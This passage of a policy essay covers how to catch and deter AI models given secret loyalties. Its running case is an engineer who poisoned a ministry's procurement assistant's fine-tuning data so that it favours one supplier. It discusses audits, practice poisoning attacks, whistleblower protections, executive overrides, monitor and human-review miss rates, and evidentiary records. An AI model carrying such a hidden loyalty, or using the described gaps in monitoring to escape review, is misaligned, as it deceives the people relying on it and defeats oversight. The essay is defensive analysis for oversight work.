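Partial access defeats the purpose of an independent assessment. In the most extensive one so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. The assessment was also supposed to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped midway. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

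Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise practice attacks. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into a developer's systems, while specialist security firms, starting with various levels of access, would try to poison a model on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. An exercise that gave the attackers only a fine-tuning engineer's access would show whether one engineer could rig a model alone. If so, managers who saw the result and changed nothing could hardly claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

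### Staff who report

The Volkswagen employee who told Californian officials about the test software had to disobey his supervisors to do it. Protection for such people would have to include a way to report outside the chain of command, a guarantee that confidentiality agreements do not apply, and a remedy against dismissal. This protection makes every accomplice a risk to whoever planted the behaviour. It also leads to dated warnings, like the email a Volkswagen engineer sent in 2006, and a manager who received one cannot easily claim ignorance.

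Reporting fails when no one witnesses the act, as in the engineer's case. It could also fail in larger schemes if AI agents replace the accomplices, as predicted in the coup argument. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If such agents carried out a secret instruction, investigators would have to rely on the log.

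### When the suspect runs the company

Most of these measures assume that someone senior to the planter wants to catch them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and states as the greatest worry. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems directly, use versions of a model that refuse nothing, and bypass security rules. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can present unusual access as a business need and influence the company's own reviews. An approval rule does not constrain a chief executive who can overrule the second approver.

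Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions that only people may take, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The list would limit what a misbehaving AI could do, but it would leave those decisions with chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, who are the hardest people to check.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that secret loyalties, unlike declared ones, require technical solutions. Kwon and colleagues recommend "zero-trust" control of training systems, which means checking every user each time, including executives. An executive who wanted to change the training data would need the same second approval as an engineer. The company could keep an override for emergencies, provided that each use automatically sent a record to someone the executive cannot dismiss. If a regulator already held a hash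 of that record, the executive could not change the hash.

He may also choose the auditor, or control the software the auditor uses. Kwon and colleagues therefore want governments to get evaluation tools from a source independent of the developer, and to buy AI from more than one company. It would also help if someone else appointed the auditor and the company could not end the contract early. A government has little reason to look for a loyalty to itself, so two auditors appointed by different bodies would be safer than one.

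Security standards can easily overlook the executive. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels of protection, sorted by the attacker's resources. The lowest covers disgruntled employees and groups with up to $1 million and about ten professionals, and the highest covers states that can spend nearly $1 billion and use 1,000 people. The engineer belongs at the lowest level, so fairly modest protection might have been enough. An executive may have no more money or helpers than a criminal gang, but he has authority over the people who run the defences.

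### What developers publish and what governments ask for

The figures that developers published voluntarily in 2026 mostly concern their AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read at most about one in a million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reporting implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions reached a human reviewer.

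Suppose a monitor misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and people wrongly dismiss a share *r* of the genuine ones it flags. If people look at every flag, the total share missed is

m + (1 − m)r.

If automatic reviewers miss 30% of harmful actions (*m*) and human reviewers miss 20% of those flagged (*r*), 44% of harmful actions get through. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has tested the automatic reviewers at both companies by planting failures for them to find. No developer has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, so outsiders have no good estimate of *r*. At Anthropic, people see only a tiny fraction of the flags.

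None of this monitoring would have covered an engineer who wrote examples by hand. The usual model reports would not show who had approved the engineer's file either, because they describe individual models at public release, not how the company organises its research.

Pistillo and colleagues list several legal duties and promises. California and New York have laws that call for safety frameworks or protocols, and companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have promised to share safety and security reports with the EU's AI Office. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would also require frameworks and give the US commerce secretary emergency powers. Any of these documents would help in the ministry's case only if it had to describe who can change the training data and who checks them. A general promise to manage serious risks would not be enough.

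Two proposals come closer. Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a reporting standard, which could include the share of planted flaws, such as a backdoored code change, that get past all the reviewers. They designed the standard for misbehaving agents, but it would also reveal weaknesses that a dishonest employee could use. Banerjee and Aarne's proposed NIST standards would explicitly cover secret loyalties, along with data histories, access rules and insider monitoring. Companies could ignore these standards, but government buyers could require them in contracts.

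### What the checks cost

Companies have a strong commercial reason to avoid waiting for approvals. If a share *s* of the work has to proceed at human speed and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

This is Amdahl's law, which Pistillo and colleagues use to explain why developers keep removing human steps. When *k* is 20, the process runs about 6.9 times as fast if people do 10% of the work, and about 10.3 times as fast if they do 5%. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company could limit the slowdown by requiring a second approval only for changes that affect what a model learns or which model goes into service.

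Restricting what insiders know and giving outsiders access both carry risks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on data filters among separate teams, so that no insider knows how to get past all of them. They admit that this may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. If an outside auditor takes away a copy of the weights, there is another place someone could steal them from, so it is safer for the auditor to work on the company's premises.

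The harm to staff is harder to measure. If monitoring wrongly flags one honest employee in a hundred, a company with 2,000 employees will investigate about 20 innocent people, whether or not anyone there has planted a hidden behaviour. Employees who expect to be wrongly flagged may stop trying unusual experiments, including legitimate research on backdoors. But good records can also clear people. With them, the tester in the ministry's case could prove which tenders the test contained, and the colleague who merged the files could prove that the examples arrived in that form.

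### The records the ministry needed

No single record would have settled the case, because the engineer could have explained away most of them one at a time.

| Record | What it could establish | What the engineer could still claim |
|---|---|---|
| The version from before the fine-tuning run | The run introduced the preference | Someone else's examples caused it |
| The training file, with a contributor for each example | The engineer submitted the examples that caused it | They came from a file of bad past decisions |
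| The approval form | The engineer gave a false source for them | It was a mix-up between two files |
| The log of tests before release | The engineer had checked that supplier in tenders with the feature | It was a routine check |

The log of tests is the most damaging record the company could hold, because it is evidence that the engineer knew the rule. Someone doing a routine check would be unlikely to test one obscure supplier with one unremarkable feature and then not mention that the supplier always won. Combined with a false source on the approval form, the log would make an innocent explanation very unlikely. If the engineer ran those tests at home, investigators would need evidence from outside the company, such as a payment from the supplier.

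The earlier version and the labelled training file would have been enough for the company to find out within days that its own training run had introduced the preference, and whose examples to examine first, before it told anyone that the AI had malfunctioned. But the scandal broke a year after the assistant entered service. A company that deletes its logs after a month would have had nothing left to examine, so the ministry's purchase contract needed to require the company to keep these records.
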